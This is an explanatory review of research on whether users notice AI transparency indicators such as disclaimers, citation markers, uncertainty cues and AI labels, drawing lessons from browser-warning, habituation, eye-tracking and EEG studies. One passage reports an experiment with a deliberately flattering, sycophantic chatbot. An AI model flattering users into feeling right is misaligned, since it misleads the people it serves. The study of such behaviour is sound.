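# Whether users notice the transparency indicators in AI interfaces

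## What the indicators are and what it means to notice one

Transparency indicators are parts of an interface meant to tell users what an AI system is, what it did, or how far to believe it. Chatbots, AI search tools and video platforms use them. Examples include a line under the text box warning that the system makes mistakes, a numbered icon at the end of a sentence that links to a web page, and a tag below a video marking it as AI-generated. Companies add them by choice or because a law requires it, assuming that people will see them and adjust what they believe or do. Researchers have tested that assumption by recording eye movements, asking people what they remember, logging clicks and running experiments. Their results often conflict, partly because "noticing" covers several different events.

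### Five kinds of indicator

A search indicator shows that the system looked something up. When Google's Gemini chatbot runs its "Double-check response" feature, for example, a status line steps through messages such as "Searching on Google" and "Evaluating Gemini's statements". Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an undated write-up of the feature as an example of interface design, presents the wait as a chance to teach users how the check works. Users should conclude from the messages that the system consulted outside pages and did not just draw on its training. They may also conclude that the pages support the answer, but the status line doesn't show whether they do.

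Citation markers attach a particular source to an answer. In ChatGPT, a user can select a citation to open the source or, on a desktop, point at it for a preview, and a Sources button opens a list. Users are meant to infer that the claim has support anyone can inspect. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* warns that citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and asks users to open the source and see whether it backs the answer. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* gives users of the Claude chatbot much the same advice. Both companies present citations as a way to check an answer, but a hurried reader can easily assume that someone has already checked it.

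Markers also differ between products. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine chat systems in July 2025. All nine placed references within the text, but only five used numbers, six added a sidebar and two put references ahead of the answer, so a finding about one product's markers may not apply to another's. A phrase such as "according to experts" can also imitate a marker, though it gives the reader nothing to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 chatbot answers to which a user had replied. Phrases that invoked research, reports or experts appeared in 31.9% of them, and a written-out web address appeared in 1.33%. The real gap is probably smaller, because saved conversations can lack links that the original screen displayed.

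Gemini's double-check ends with an uncertainty cue, a sign of how confident the system is in all or part of an answer. Gemini highlights some statements in green and some in orange and leaves others plain, depending on how closely they resemble Google search results. The green statements warrant more trust than the orange ones, which are worth rechecking. Uncertainty cues are the only kind of indicator whose main purpose is to distinguish the better parts of an answer from the worse. Users must click "Understand the results" to open a pop-up that explains the colours.

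Standing disclaimers appear under right and wrong answers alike, so they cannot help users tell the two apart. ChatGPT's disclaimer, reproduced in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* (2025), reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A February 2024 screenshot in Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* shows the line "Generated content may be inaccurate or false" in the open-source chatbot Hugging Chat. Users should infer from such disclaimers that any answer may be wrong and that the important ones need checking. Many people already know that AI makes mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of whom said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and responded better to guidance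 on checking results.

AI labels indicate where a text, image or video came from. YouTube at first put its label for most videos in the expanded description, which a viewer has to open, and used a more prominent one for sensitive topics such as health and elections, according to its post *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. In 2026 the company moved the label for realistic AI content to just below the player, and onto the picture itself for short-form videos (YouTube, *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*). A viewer who notices the label should infer that the scene may never have happened. Viewers may also infer that an unlabelled video is real, which is safe only if platforms label nearly all AI content. In December 2026 Meta announced that realistic AI content on Instagram and Facebook must carry a label and that it would limit the reach of posts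 without one. Harrison Dupré (2026) questions how well the company will enforce the rule in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

### From display to action

Before a user can make any of these inferences, the product has to display the indicator, and the user has to look at it, notice it, understand it, remember it for as long as it matters, and act on it.

Researchers who study safety warnings on medicines, alcohol and machinery worked out a chain like this long before chatbots. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues published the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in 1999. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a message that leaves a source and travels through a channel to a receiver. To affect the receiver's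 behaviour, the message must then pass through attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation. If it is blocked at any stage, it doesn't reach the later ones. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) divides attention into two steps, in which a person's attention switches to the warning and then stays there long enough to take it in. It also puts memory alongside comprehension.

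The six steps from display to action follow that model with small changes. Looking and noticing are separate steps here, because a user's eyes can rest on small print while they think about something else. Beliefs and motivation are part of the final step, so a user who understands a disclaimer but doesn't care about it drops out between remembering and acting.

Whether users look at an indicator depends a good deal on its salience, meaning how strongly it draws attention compared with what surrounds it. Wogalter and his co-authors list large bold print, high contrast, colour, borders and symbols among the things that raise salience, and add that a warning works best close to the hazard in time and place. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the file cabinet they were working with. A disclaimer in small type at the foot of a chat window has few of these advantages,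 and users also respond to it less as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

People can notice an indicator and still misinterpret it. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice, most with a disclaimer. Their written comments showed that some took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One respondent gained confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The study is small and most of its participants held master's degrees, so it shows that this misreading occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is.

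Users need to remember a warning if the problem it describes comes up later. For example, a user who reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on the first day needs to recall it when they get a false answer a month later. A user who clicks a citation as soon as they see it does not have to remember it.

*How to design browser security and privacy alerts* (2018) calls the model somewhat unrealistic because it leaves out noise, the interference a message meets on its way. That criticism is fair for the original model, but the version Mayhorn and Wogalter describe already includes environmental influences such as poor lighting and other text on the label. The strict order is also a simplification. Wogalter and colleagues say that a familiar warning can prompt a memory of the hazard even when it gets little conscious attention. The model is most useful for showing where people drop out.

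Here is an example with invented figures. An AI answer contains a false claim, and a citation marker beside the claim leads to a page that contradicts it. One product uses a small grey number as its marker, and another uses a bright icon that few people understand. A thousand people open the answer in each product.

| People remaining after each step (invented figures) | Small number | Bright icon |
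|---|---|---|
| Open the page | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the marker on their screen | 900 | 1,000 |
| Look at it | 540 | 900 |
| Notice it | 270 | 810 |
| Understand what it is for | 216 | 162 |
| Remember it when they come to judge the claim | 162 | 108 |
| Open the source | 54 | 54 |

Both products end with 54 people opening the source, but they lose people at different steps, so the final count alone doesn't show what to fix. If the first company made its number so prominent that everyone who looked at it noticed it, and the later rates held, the final count would double to 108. The same improvement to the bright icon would raise its count only from 54 to 60, because nine in ten of the people who look at it already notice it. Explaining the icon would help more, since its count would also reach 108 if two in five of the people who notice it understood it, instead of one in five.

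The condition about later rates may not hold. People who notice a marker only when it is enlarged may care less about sources than those who noticed the small one, which would make the gain smaller. Some of the 54 might also have checked the claim without any marker. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time.

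The final count doesn't show which step failed, so it matters which step a method observes. Eye trackers record fixations, brief pauses of the eyes on one spot, which show that people looked but not whether anything registered. Questions about what people saw mix noticing with remembering, because someone who noticed a label and forgot it gives the same answer as someone who never noticed it. People also report on things that were not there. In Todkar's study, participants who saw a passage with no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top. Click logs capture one form of action and miss the user who glances at the name of a source and decides that is enough. Ouyang and Narechania, who logged hovers and clicks, acknowledge that the cursor is an incomplete measure of attention. Biswas and Lin could count users who asked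 a chatbot for its source, but their chat transcripts don't record clicks on sources or visits to other websites. An experiment that randomly assigns people to see an indicator or not can isolate the indicator's effect, but it usually measures an outcome at the end of the chain, so a result of "no effect" could reflect a failure at any of the six steps. Wogalter and his co-authors prefer to measure compliance in real settings and, where that is impossible, to combine several measures.

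### Trust, reliance and calibration

Experimenters also measure different outcomes. Some ask participants how much they trust the system, while others observe whether participants follow its advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting or following the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it, since a sceptical user in a hurry may still accept an answer.

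In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they meant to make amends.

Users need calibration, meaning that their reliance on a system matches its actual correctness. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, gives an example of both ways this can fail. Drivers who distrust a capable system keep hold of the wheel and lose the benefit, while drivers who trust it too much endanger themselves and others.

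| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **User rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, defines over-reliance and under-reliance in this way and says appropriate reliance depends on telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Agreement alone doesn't show reliance, because a person who already had the right answer and keeps it when the AI agrees may not have relied on the AI at all. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore had participants answer a question alone, then see a language model's advice, then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both, and records whether the person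 switched.

One of the measures in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* is a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of correct advice that people follow) ÷ (share of wrong advice that people follow)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow wrong advice as readily as correct advice. The higher the ratio, the better they discriminate.

A second invented example shows how a cue can lower trust without changing calibration. A system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. For simplicity, every accepted answer counts as reliance.

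| Invented figures | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Ratio | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 72 | 18 | 1 | 74 |
| General warning | 60 | 15 | 1 | 65 |
| Cue that picks out doubtful answers | 72 | 6 | 3 | 86 |

With no cue, users accept 90% of answers, right and wrong alike. With the general warning, they accept 75% of both. Their trust ratings also fall, so the warning would look successful on a questionnaire. But users still cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and they avoid three errors while rejecting twelve more right answers. Only the cue that marks doubtful answers improves calibration, and it does so without making users reject more right answers.

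For every three errors the general warning prevents, it leads users to reject twelve right answers, so it is worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but it seldom is for a film recommendation. The warning does less harm if users respond to it by looking answers up, because a user who checks a right answer loses a few minutes but keeps the answer.

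## Evidence from browser warnings and advertising disclosures

Researchers measured whether people notice small on-screen indicators well before chatbots had any. Security specialists studied the padlock in the browser's address bar and the warnings shown before dangerous sites. The same kind of question applies to the labels that distinguish paid articles and search results from ordinary ones. The browser research is more useful for judging AI interfaces because browser makers could observe what millions of people did when an indicator changed.

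### Signs that users had to look for

A padlock means a page uses HTTPS, a protocol that encrypts traffic between the browser and the website and checks that the connection leads to the address on the screen. Browser makers hoped the padlock would help against phishing, in which a criminal copies a site, such as a bank's, to collect passwords. A careful user would look for the padlock before typing a password and stop if it was missing.

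*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people respond to warnings and missing security indicators. The researchers recruited 67 customers of one bank around Harvard University and gave each of them five online errands to do alone on a laptop. Software on the laptop altered the bank's pages before they reached the browser. During the third errand, it removed the padlock and "https". During the fourth, it also removed a picture that the customer had chosen earlier and that the bank told customers to look for before entering a password. During the fifth, it replaced the login page with a full-page warning that advised closing the site.

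| Change to the login page | All who entered their password | Those using their own account |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Chosen picture also removed | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they could not verify. They recorded whether people entered a password, not what they looked at, so the figures don't show whether people missed the change or saw it and carried on. Nobody mentioned the missing padlock when asked about difficulties with the third task. Three people referred to HTTPS signs in a later questionnaire, so ignorance of those signs cannot explain every case.

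The full-page warning stopped far more people than the missing indicators did, but other factors may explain part of the difference. Everyone saw the changes in the same order, so the first two may have made people suspicious before the warning appeared. The warning was also new to almost all of them. Participants who played the part of a doctor with a test account were less careful than those who risked their own accounts. Telling some of the role-players that their character worried about security made no measurable difference.

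The chosen picture did some harm, as one participant said he ignored the warning once he saw the right picture. Banks had encouraged this reasoning. Bank of America, for example, told customers that recognising their picture meant they were on its genuine site "for sure", although other researchers had shown that an attacker could capture and display the picture.

### Warnings that block the page

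Laboratory results like these gave security experts a low opinion of users. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) checked that opinion against ordinary browsing. They counted 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013, using data from Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage statistics. Each warning filled the page, so users had to either leave or click through.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
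|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate (the browser cannot verify the site's identity) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, with the exception of Chrome's certificate warning. Part of the difference between the two certificate figures arose because Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times would have a clickthrough rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

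False alarms probably matter as well. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but certificate warnings often appear because a site's owner has made a mistake, which the browser usually can't tell from an attack. Clicking through a certificate warning may therefore be sensible, and a high click-through rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

The timing data suggest that many people hardly considered the warning. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than the rarer types. They opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link for only 1.6% of certificate warnings.

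People will almost certainly notice a blocking warning, but they may not read it. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2006 laboratory study by Dhamija and colleagues in which 15 of 22 people quickly dismissed a certificate warning without reading it, and only one participant could later report its contents. Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with stronger visual cues, and more users followed its advice, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*. As the headline implies, a design can improve users' behavior without improving their understanding.

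The most direct comparison of passive and blocking warnings comes from another laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review. Egelman and colleagues sent imitation phishing emails to 60 people who believed they were taking part in research on shopping. Among those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, which let them keep using the page, 90% gave their details to the fake site. So did 45% of those who saw the same browser's blocking warning, but none of those who saw Firefox's blocking warning. Interrupting people helped much more than a passive warning, but the difference between the two blocking warnings shows that their design mattered too.

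### The company name and the padlock

Google later tested a passive indicator on far more users than a laboratory study could include. Browsers used to display a company's legal name and country beside the web address if the company had bought an extended-validation certificate, which requires a more thorough check of its legal identity. A user on a fake site might then notice that the name was missing.

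For two weeks in January 2019, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (*The Web's Identity Crisis*, 2019) tested the company name that Chrome showed beside the address of sites with extended validation certificates. They hid the name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of browsers. Users submitted forms at a rate of 43.45% with the name and 43.49% without it, and the margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 0.4 percentage points either way. The researchers also found no significant change in downloads, time on the page or use of saved card details. Visits fell measurably at only one of the 20 most popular sites with these certificates.

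Users did open the panel of information about the site more often when the name was there, on 0.25% of page loads compared with 0.02% when it was not, but they did little more inside the panel. Clicking on the name opened the panel, and Thompson and colleagues could not tell whether people were curious about the name or had hit a large target by accident. If they were curious, then some people noticed the name and still made the same decisions.

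Every site in the experiment was genuine and had the right address, so it did not test whether a missing name helps people who already have another reason for doubt. The team's surveys provide little evidence that it does. In one, 1,242 people in the United States and Britain saw a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country beside the company name. The country made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group remarked that it looked odd. In another survey, 1,180 people saw a Google login page at an address belonging to tinyurl.com, and 85% identified the site as Google. Six new ways of emphasising the real address did not make people significantly warier.

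In August 2019, The Register (2019) quoted the Chrome team's conclusion that the company name in the address bar "does not protect users as intended". Chrome then moved the name out of the bar.

Chrome's padlock icon lasted until 2023. Its main problem was that people who noticed it read too much into it. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022) surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States, showing them an unfamiliar online shop and asking how they judged its trustworthiness. When the padlock was present, 44% mentioned it, while 26% mentioned its absence when it was missing. Among people shown the padlock, 89% of those who mentioned it were willing to go on with their order, compared with 63% of those who did not. Among those who mentioned it, people who misunderstood it were also more likely to call the shop trustworthy.

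These people paid much more attention to the padlock than Schechter's bank customers had, as one would expect in a survey that asks about trust. The 44% is probably well above the share who would think of the padlock while shopping.

In *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), Google gave misunderstanding as one reason for retiring the padlock and said that only 11% of participants in its research knew the icon's precise meaning. In the survey, 70% correctly said that a padlock means a secure connection, but most of them were not counted in the 11% because they added something false, such as that the site itself was safe. This error matters because nearly all phishing sites now use HTTPS and so display a padlock too.

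The other reason was that the padlock no longer set many sites apart. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS. Ten years later, over 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used it. Google replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon and kept the "not secure" mark for pages without HTTPS. In slides for their 2019 paper, Thompson and colleagues compared marking insecure pages to a car's "check engine" light, and marking secure pages to an "engine OK" light, which warns drivers only if they notice it has gone out.

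### How repetition wears a warning down

People may notice a sign on the first day and stop noticing it by the end of the week. This habituation is hard to measure from behaviour alone, because a person who dismisses a warning may be used to it or may disagree with it. Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and their colleagues therefore measured brain activity and eye movements as well as behaviour.

For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same hour on five consecutive days. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for neural activity. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated each warning's severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between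 showings by gaining a symbol or a red background, or by jiggling or growing as they appeared.

Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings were repeated. To distinguish this from tiredness, the researchers compared it with the response to pictures that participants had not seen before. Eye fixations also fell, from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, they fell by about 0.31 with each repetition of an unchanging warning and about 0.20 with each repetition of a varied one, so variation slowed the decline by roughly a third. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and no better for the varied warnings.

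People who make fewer fixations on a familiar warning may still recognise it at a glance and know its content, because they remember the parts they don't look at. But they may also miss changes to that content. Vance and colleagues cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession. When its content changed, only 14% recognised the change immediately.

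The scanner experiment was also unlike normal life, since its fifteen participants saw warnings 160 times a day. The team's second experiment followed people for three weeks as they installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw an average of about five permission warnings a day. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower among those who received varied warnings, who were still heeding them at a high rate after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018), a press release from the researchers' university, says that people heeded the varied warnings "20 percent more of the time". Because the scanner and field results agree, they are much more convincing together than either would be alone.

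Habituation can also spread to warnings that people have never seen. In an online experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues found that people who had grown used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and heeded it less. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and fatigue did not explain it. A 2025 paper with the same main title reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which making the two look different, or require different responses, reduced the carry-over.

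### Labels on paid content

Native advertising is paid material that resembles the articles around it, so a small label may be the only clear sign that someone paid for it. Consumer-protection rules require advertisers to make such material recognisable as advertising. Paid search results pose a similar problem because they resemble the unpaid results around them.

The browser surveys suggest why readers could miss advertising labels. Thompson and colleagues found that people judged a login page more by its content than by the browser's indicators, and most people in the padlock survey likewise cited the shop's look, structure or content. Readers who judge pages this way could mistake an advertisement for an article if it looks like one. This is only an inference from browser research, and it doesn't show how many readers miss the label or how much its position and wording matter.

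### What should carry over to AI interfaces

People should overlook missing indicators in AI interfaces almost as often as they do in browsers. In Schechter's study, none of the bank customers stopped when the padlock disappeared, even with their own money at risk. A chatbot user is unlikely to do better at noticing that one sentence in an answer lacks a citation marker, or a viewer at noticing that a video lacks an AI label. This is a problem for products that rely on users to draw conclusions from a missing indicator.

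Users probably read too much into reassuring signs in AI interfaces too. Like the padlock, a citation marker can suggest more checking than anyone has done. The comparison is limited because the padlock concerns encryption, which few people understand, whereas anyone can open a cited source and read it. The 11% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people misunderstand citations.

The success of blocking warnings is harder to transfer to chatbots. Browsers rarely interrupt people, and their malware and phishing warnings are nearly always right. A chatbot's disclaimer is always on screen. If the chatbot is right 19 times out of 20, the disclaimer appears with 19 correct answers for every wrong one, which makes it more like a certificate warning with many false alarms. If users had to click past it before each answer, they would notice it at first, but the habituation results suggest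 that they would soon click without reading. The right response is also less obvious than leaving a phishing site, because a user who reads "check important info" has to decide what is important and then spend time checking it.

Brains generally habituate to repeated signals, so habituation surely affects AI interfaces, but the measured rates may not apply. The scanner participants had to look at every warning and rate it. Users don't have to respond to a line of grey text under a chat box, and many may never have paid it enough attention for habituation to reduce it much. Changing the text's colour every few days might attract a few more glances, but would not make it more informative. Habituation carrying over between similar-looking messages is a more practical concern. If a company shows a rare and serious warning in the same style as its permanent disclaimer, users may ignore both.

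Advertising labels resemble labels on AI-generated content more than they resemble chatbot disclaimers, because native advertisements and realistic AI videos can both be mistaken for something else. Chatbot users generally know they are talking to a machine.

An AI product could come closer to the conditions in which browser warnings worked if it interrupted users only when it had a specific reason for doubt, such as a cited page that contradicts the answer. The system would have to detect its own errors well enough to keep false alarms rare.

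## What eye tracking and brain recordings show

Schechter's study left open whether bank customers had overlooked the missing padlock or decided to carry on without it. Eye tracking and brain recordings can help show which happened, because they record people's responses while the indicator is on the screen. Researchers have recently applied both to AI disclosures. There is fair evidence that a disclosure changes how people look at a page, but much weaker evidence on how many people notice the disclosure itself.

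### What an eye tracker records

A laboratory eye tracker films the eyes and calculates where on the screen they are pointing, between 60 and 1,000 times a second in these studies. A fixation, or pause on one spot, typically lasts about a quarter of a second, and then the eyes jump to another spot in a movement called a saccade. Researchers count both, add up the length of the fixations, and sometimes measure the time to first fixation, the delay before the eyes first land on something.

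Researchers connect these measurements to an indicator by drawing a boundary around part of the screen and counting only the fixations inside it. To measure how long people looked at an AI label, they have to draw the boundary around the label rather than the whole page.

Even with a tight boundary, an eye tracker measures whether people look at something, not whether they notice it. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) describes an older experiment in which radiologists searching scans for lung nodules looked at an inserted picture of a gorilla and did not report it. Deng's own experiment used webcams to track the eyes of 59 people as they judged whether AI had altered a picture, for instance by replacing a dog with a cat or a toaster. They looked at the altered area in 1,381 of 1,704 trials but judged only about half of the altered pictures correctly. The size of the altered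 area mainly affected whether people looked at it, while its plausibility mainly affected whether they recognised it as fake.

The radiologists are the better example of looking without noticing, because people who saw Deng's cat may have noticed it and had no reason to doubt it. Webcam tracking is also imprecise, so some people may have been looking somewhere other than where the tracker recorded.

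### Short and detailed disclosures

News readers seem to look at a page longest when its AI disclosure is short. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people at a research institute to read twelve short news articles that ChatGPT had lightly edited or largely written. The first four articles had no disclosure. Half the participants saw a single line above each of the other eight, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool," and the other half saw a paragraph of about 60 words explaining what the AI had done, how people had reviewed the article and where to report errors.

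The researchers told participants to read the disclosure before the article, but six of the 40, three in each group, later said that they had not noticed it or not read it in at least one session. Prajod and colleagues reasonably excluded these six, because a disclosure can't explain the behaviour of someone who never took it in. The gaze results therefore describe only the remaining participants, although the six who were excluded are the study's most direct evidence about noticing. Six out of 40 is 15%, but with so small a sample, the true rate among similar readers could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. The 15% also includes both people who never saw the text and people who saw it and skipped it. Readers at home, whom nobody has told to read the disclosure, presumably miss it more often.

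Usable gaze recordings came from 30 people. Those who saw the one-line disclosure spent about 59 seconds looking at each page and made 222 saccades (quick eye movements), compared with 49 seconds and 187 saccades for those who saw the paragraph-long disclosure. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a single line makes readers wonder how much the AI did, so they search the article for clues. Some participants complained that the line was vague. The disclosures did not seem to make reading harder, as effort ratings and pupil width, which tends to grow with mental effort, hardly differed.

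However, the boundary enclosed both the article and the disclosure, so the study cannot show how long anyone looked at the disclosure. People may have skimmed it. At their reading pace for articles without a disclosure, 60 extra words would have taken about 12 seconds, yet total viewing time was four seconds shorter. Either they read the articles much faster or they skipped most of the disclosure. In interviews, six of the remaining participants said that people would probably skip such a long text, as they do with cookie banners.

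The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each group had only about 15 people with gaze data, and each person read eight articles with a disclosure. The reported significance is about what the researchers would get if they treated all those readings as independent. If they did, a few slow readers in the one-line group could account for much of the difference. The articles without a disclosure always came first, and people may speed up with practice, which could distort the comparison between articles with and without one.

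*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the pattern. The researchers showed 60 Chinese high-school students six social-media replies from AI accounts and six news posts with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, one saw short labels and one saw more detailed labels. On the news posts, the short label stated that AI had generated the image. The detailed label added that the AI had learned from many images and that students should judge carefully.

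| Average viewing time, in seconds | No disclosure | Short | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article (Prajod and colleagues) | 53.5 | 58.7 | 49.5 |
| News post with AI picture (Chen and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Reply from AI account (Chen and colleagues) | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

For news, viewing times followed the same order in both studies, longest with the short disclosure and shortest with the detailed one. The readers and materials were very different, so this is less likely to be a fluke. The pattern did not hold for the replies, where students spent less time looking when there was any label. The pattern may therefore apply only when people care whether something is true.

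Chen and colleagues also measured how long students looked at the label itself. They divided viewing time by the area of each element so that large elements wouldn't automatically score higher, but this puts a label with more words at a disadvantage. By this measure, students looked longer at the short label than at the detailed one on news posts. On replies the result was reversed, probably in part because students had to hold the cursor over the detailed label to open its explanation. So neither comparison clearly shows that short labels attract more attention. The averages also don't show how many students never looked at the label.

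Viewing time and trust changed in opposite directions. On news posts, the short label increased viewing time and lowered students' trust in the content. On replies, it was associated with less viewing time, more trust in the AI account and more willingness to interact with it. People may look longer at things they doubt, but two results from one small study are not enough to establish that.

Most participants Prajod and colleagues interviewed preferred the detailed disclosure, and 15 of the 34 suggested a short one that readers could expand. The expandable version would avoid both vagueness and clutter, but people may rarely expand it, just as Chrome users rarely opened the help link on certificate warnings.

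### Labels on faces and health advice

Brain recordings can pick up a reaction that people don't report. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure tiny voltage changes produced by large groups of brain cells. Researchers show participants many similar pictures and average the signal that follows each one, so that unrelated activity mostly cancels out.

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues recorded EEG and eye movements from 30 people as they looked at 240 faces for four seconds each. Half the faces were photographs and half were AI-generated. Faces had the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, and some labels were deliberately false.

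Labelled faces tended to produce a slightly larger brain response than unlabelled ones between 200 and 350 milliseconds after the picture appeared, whether or not the label was true. The researchers interpret this as people registering the label. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, faces with a false label tended to produce a larger response than unlabelled faces, which the researchers interpret as people reconsidering the face. A later response linked to emotion did not change.

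This evidence is suggestive at best, because both differences were under 0.2 microvolts and the range of plausible values for each included zero. The label was a white box in the corner of the picture, so the early response may simply reflect an extra object on the screen. People had to look away from the centre of the face to read the label, which left little time to understand the words within a third of a second. The later response also doesn't isolate the effect of a false label, because the researchers compared falsely labelled faces with unlabelled ones, not correctly labelled ones.

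The researchers had asked 169 people to rate generated faces beforehand and chose ones that reliably looked artificial. This gave participants a chance to recognise a false label, but it weakens the researchers' conclusion that viewers have little basis for rejecting one. A false label on a more convincing generated face might provoke no reaction.

The eye movements provide firmer evidence. When a label was present, fixations were about 5% shorter. The number of fixations rose by about 4% on generated faces and hardly changed on real ones, while overall viewing time stayed much the same. Mitrevska and colleagues suggest that people were checking the face against the label.

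The boundary enclosed the whole picture, including the label, so the extra fixations could also be glances at the label. People should have glanced at the label on real faces as well, which favours the checking explanation, but the two sets of faces came from different databases and differed in background and other details. The time to first fixation did not change either, but it was also measured for the whole picture, so it doesn't show how quickly people found the label.

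In a laboratory study of health information by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), forty people read twelve answers written by health professionals or a language model. A one-line label above each answer attributed it to one or the other, regardless of who had written it. The researchers marked the label as a separate region for eye tracking. Participants' fixations, saccades and pupil width varied with both the label and the true author.

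Their trust ratings are more useful for judging whether they noticed the label. Participants rated answers labelled as AI 3.67 out of 5 on average and answers labelled as human 3.80, although they trusted the answers the model had written more than the professionals' answers. The labels did not depend on who had written the text, so they could lower trust only if at least some participants noticed them. The small average difference doesn't show how many did, since it could come from slight changes in everyone's ratings or large changes in a few people's.

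Sun and colleagues also trained software to predict from gaze and bodily signals, such as heart rate and skin temperature, whether a participant's trust was high or low. It was right 73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Gaze therefore carries some information about trust, but not enough to replace asking people.

### AI summaries in search results

In *An Eye Tracking Study* (2026), Allawati, McKay and colleagues gave 36 people ten everyday questions, each with a copy of a Google results page that had an AI summary above ten ordinary results. Participants spent an average of 27.3 seconds per page looking at the summary and 14.8 seconds looking at all the ordinary results combined, although the ordinary results contained 2.8 times as many words.

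The summary's position at the top probably explains part of this, because participants spent four times as long on what they could see without scrolling as on the rest. But position can't explain all of it, because in an older study that Allawati and colleagues cite, searchers looked more at the first ordinary result than at the advertisements above it. The researchers think people were interested in the summary's content.

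A citation marker inside an AI summary therefore sits in the part of the page where people look most. This study provides no evidence on whether they look at the marker, because the researchers removed the reference links from Google's original summaries, as the links did not work with the eye-tracking set-up. People may read a summary for 27 seconds without looking at a single link, or they may look at every link and open none.

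Of the 33 participants who answered written questions about trust at the end, four were concerned that the summary did not cite its sources. Some people can evidently notice a missing indicator, but the questions about trust may have brought the missing sources to mind.

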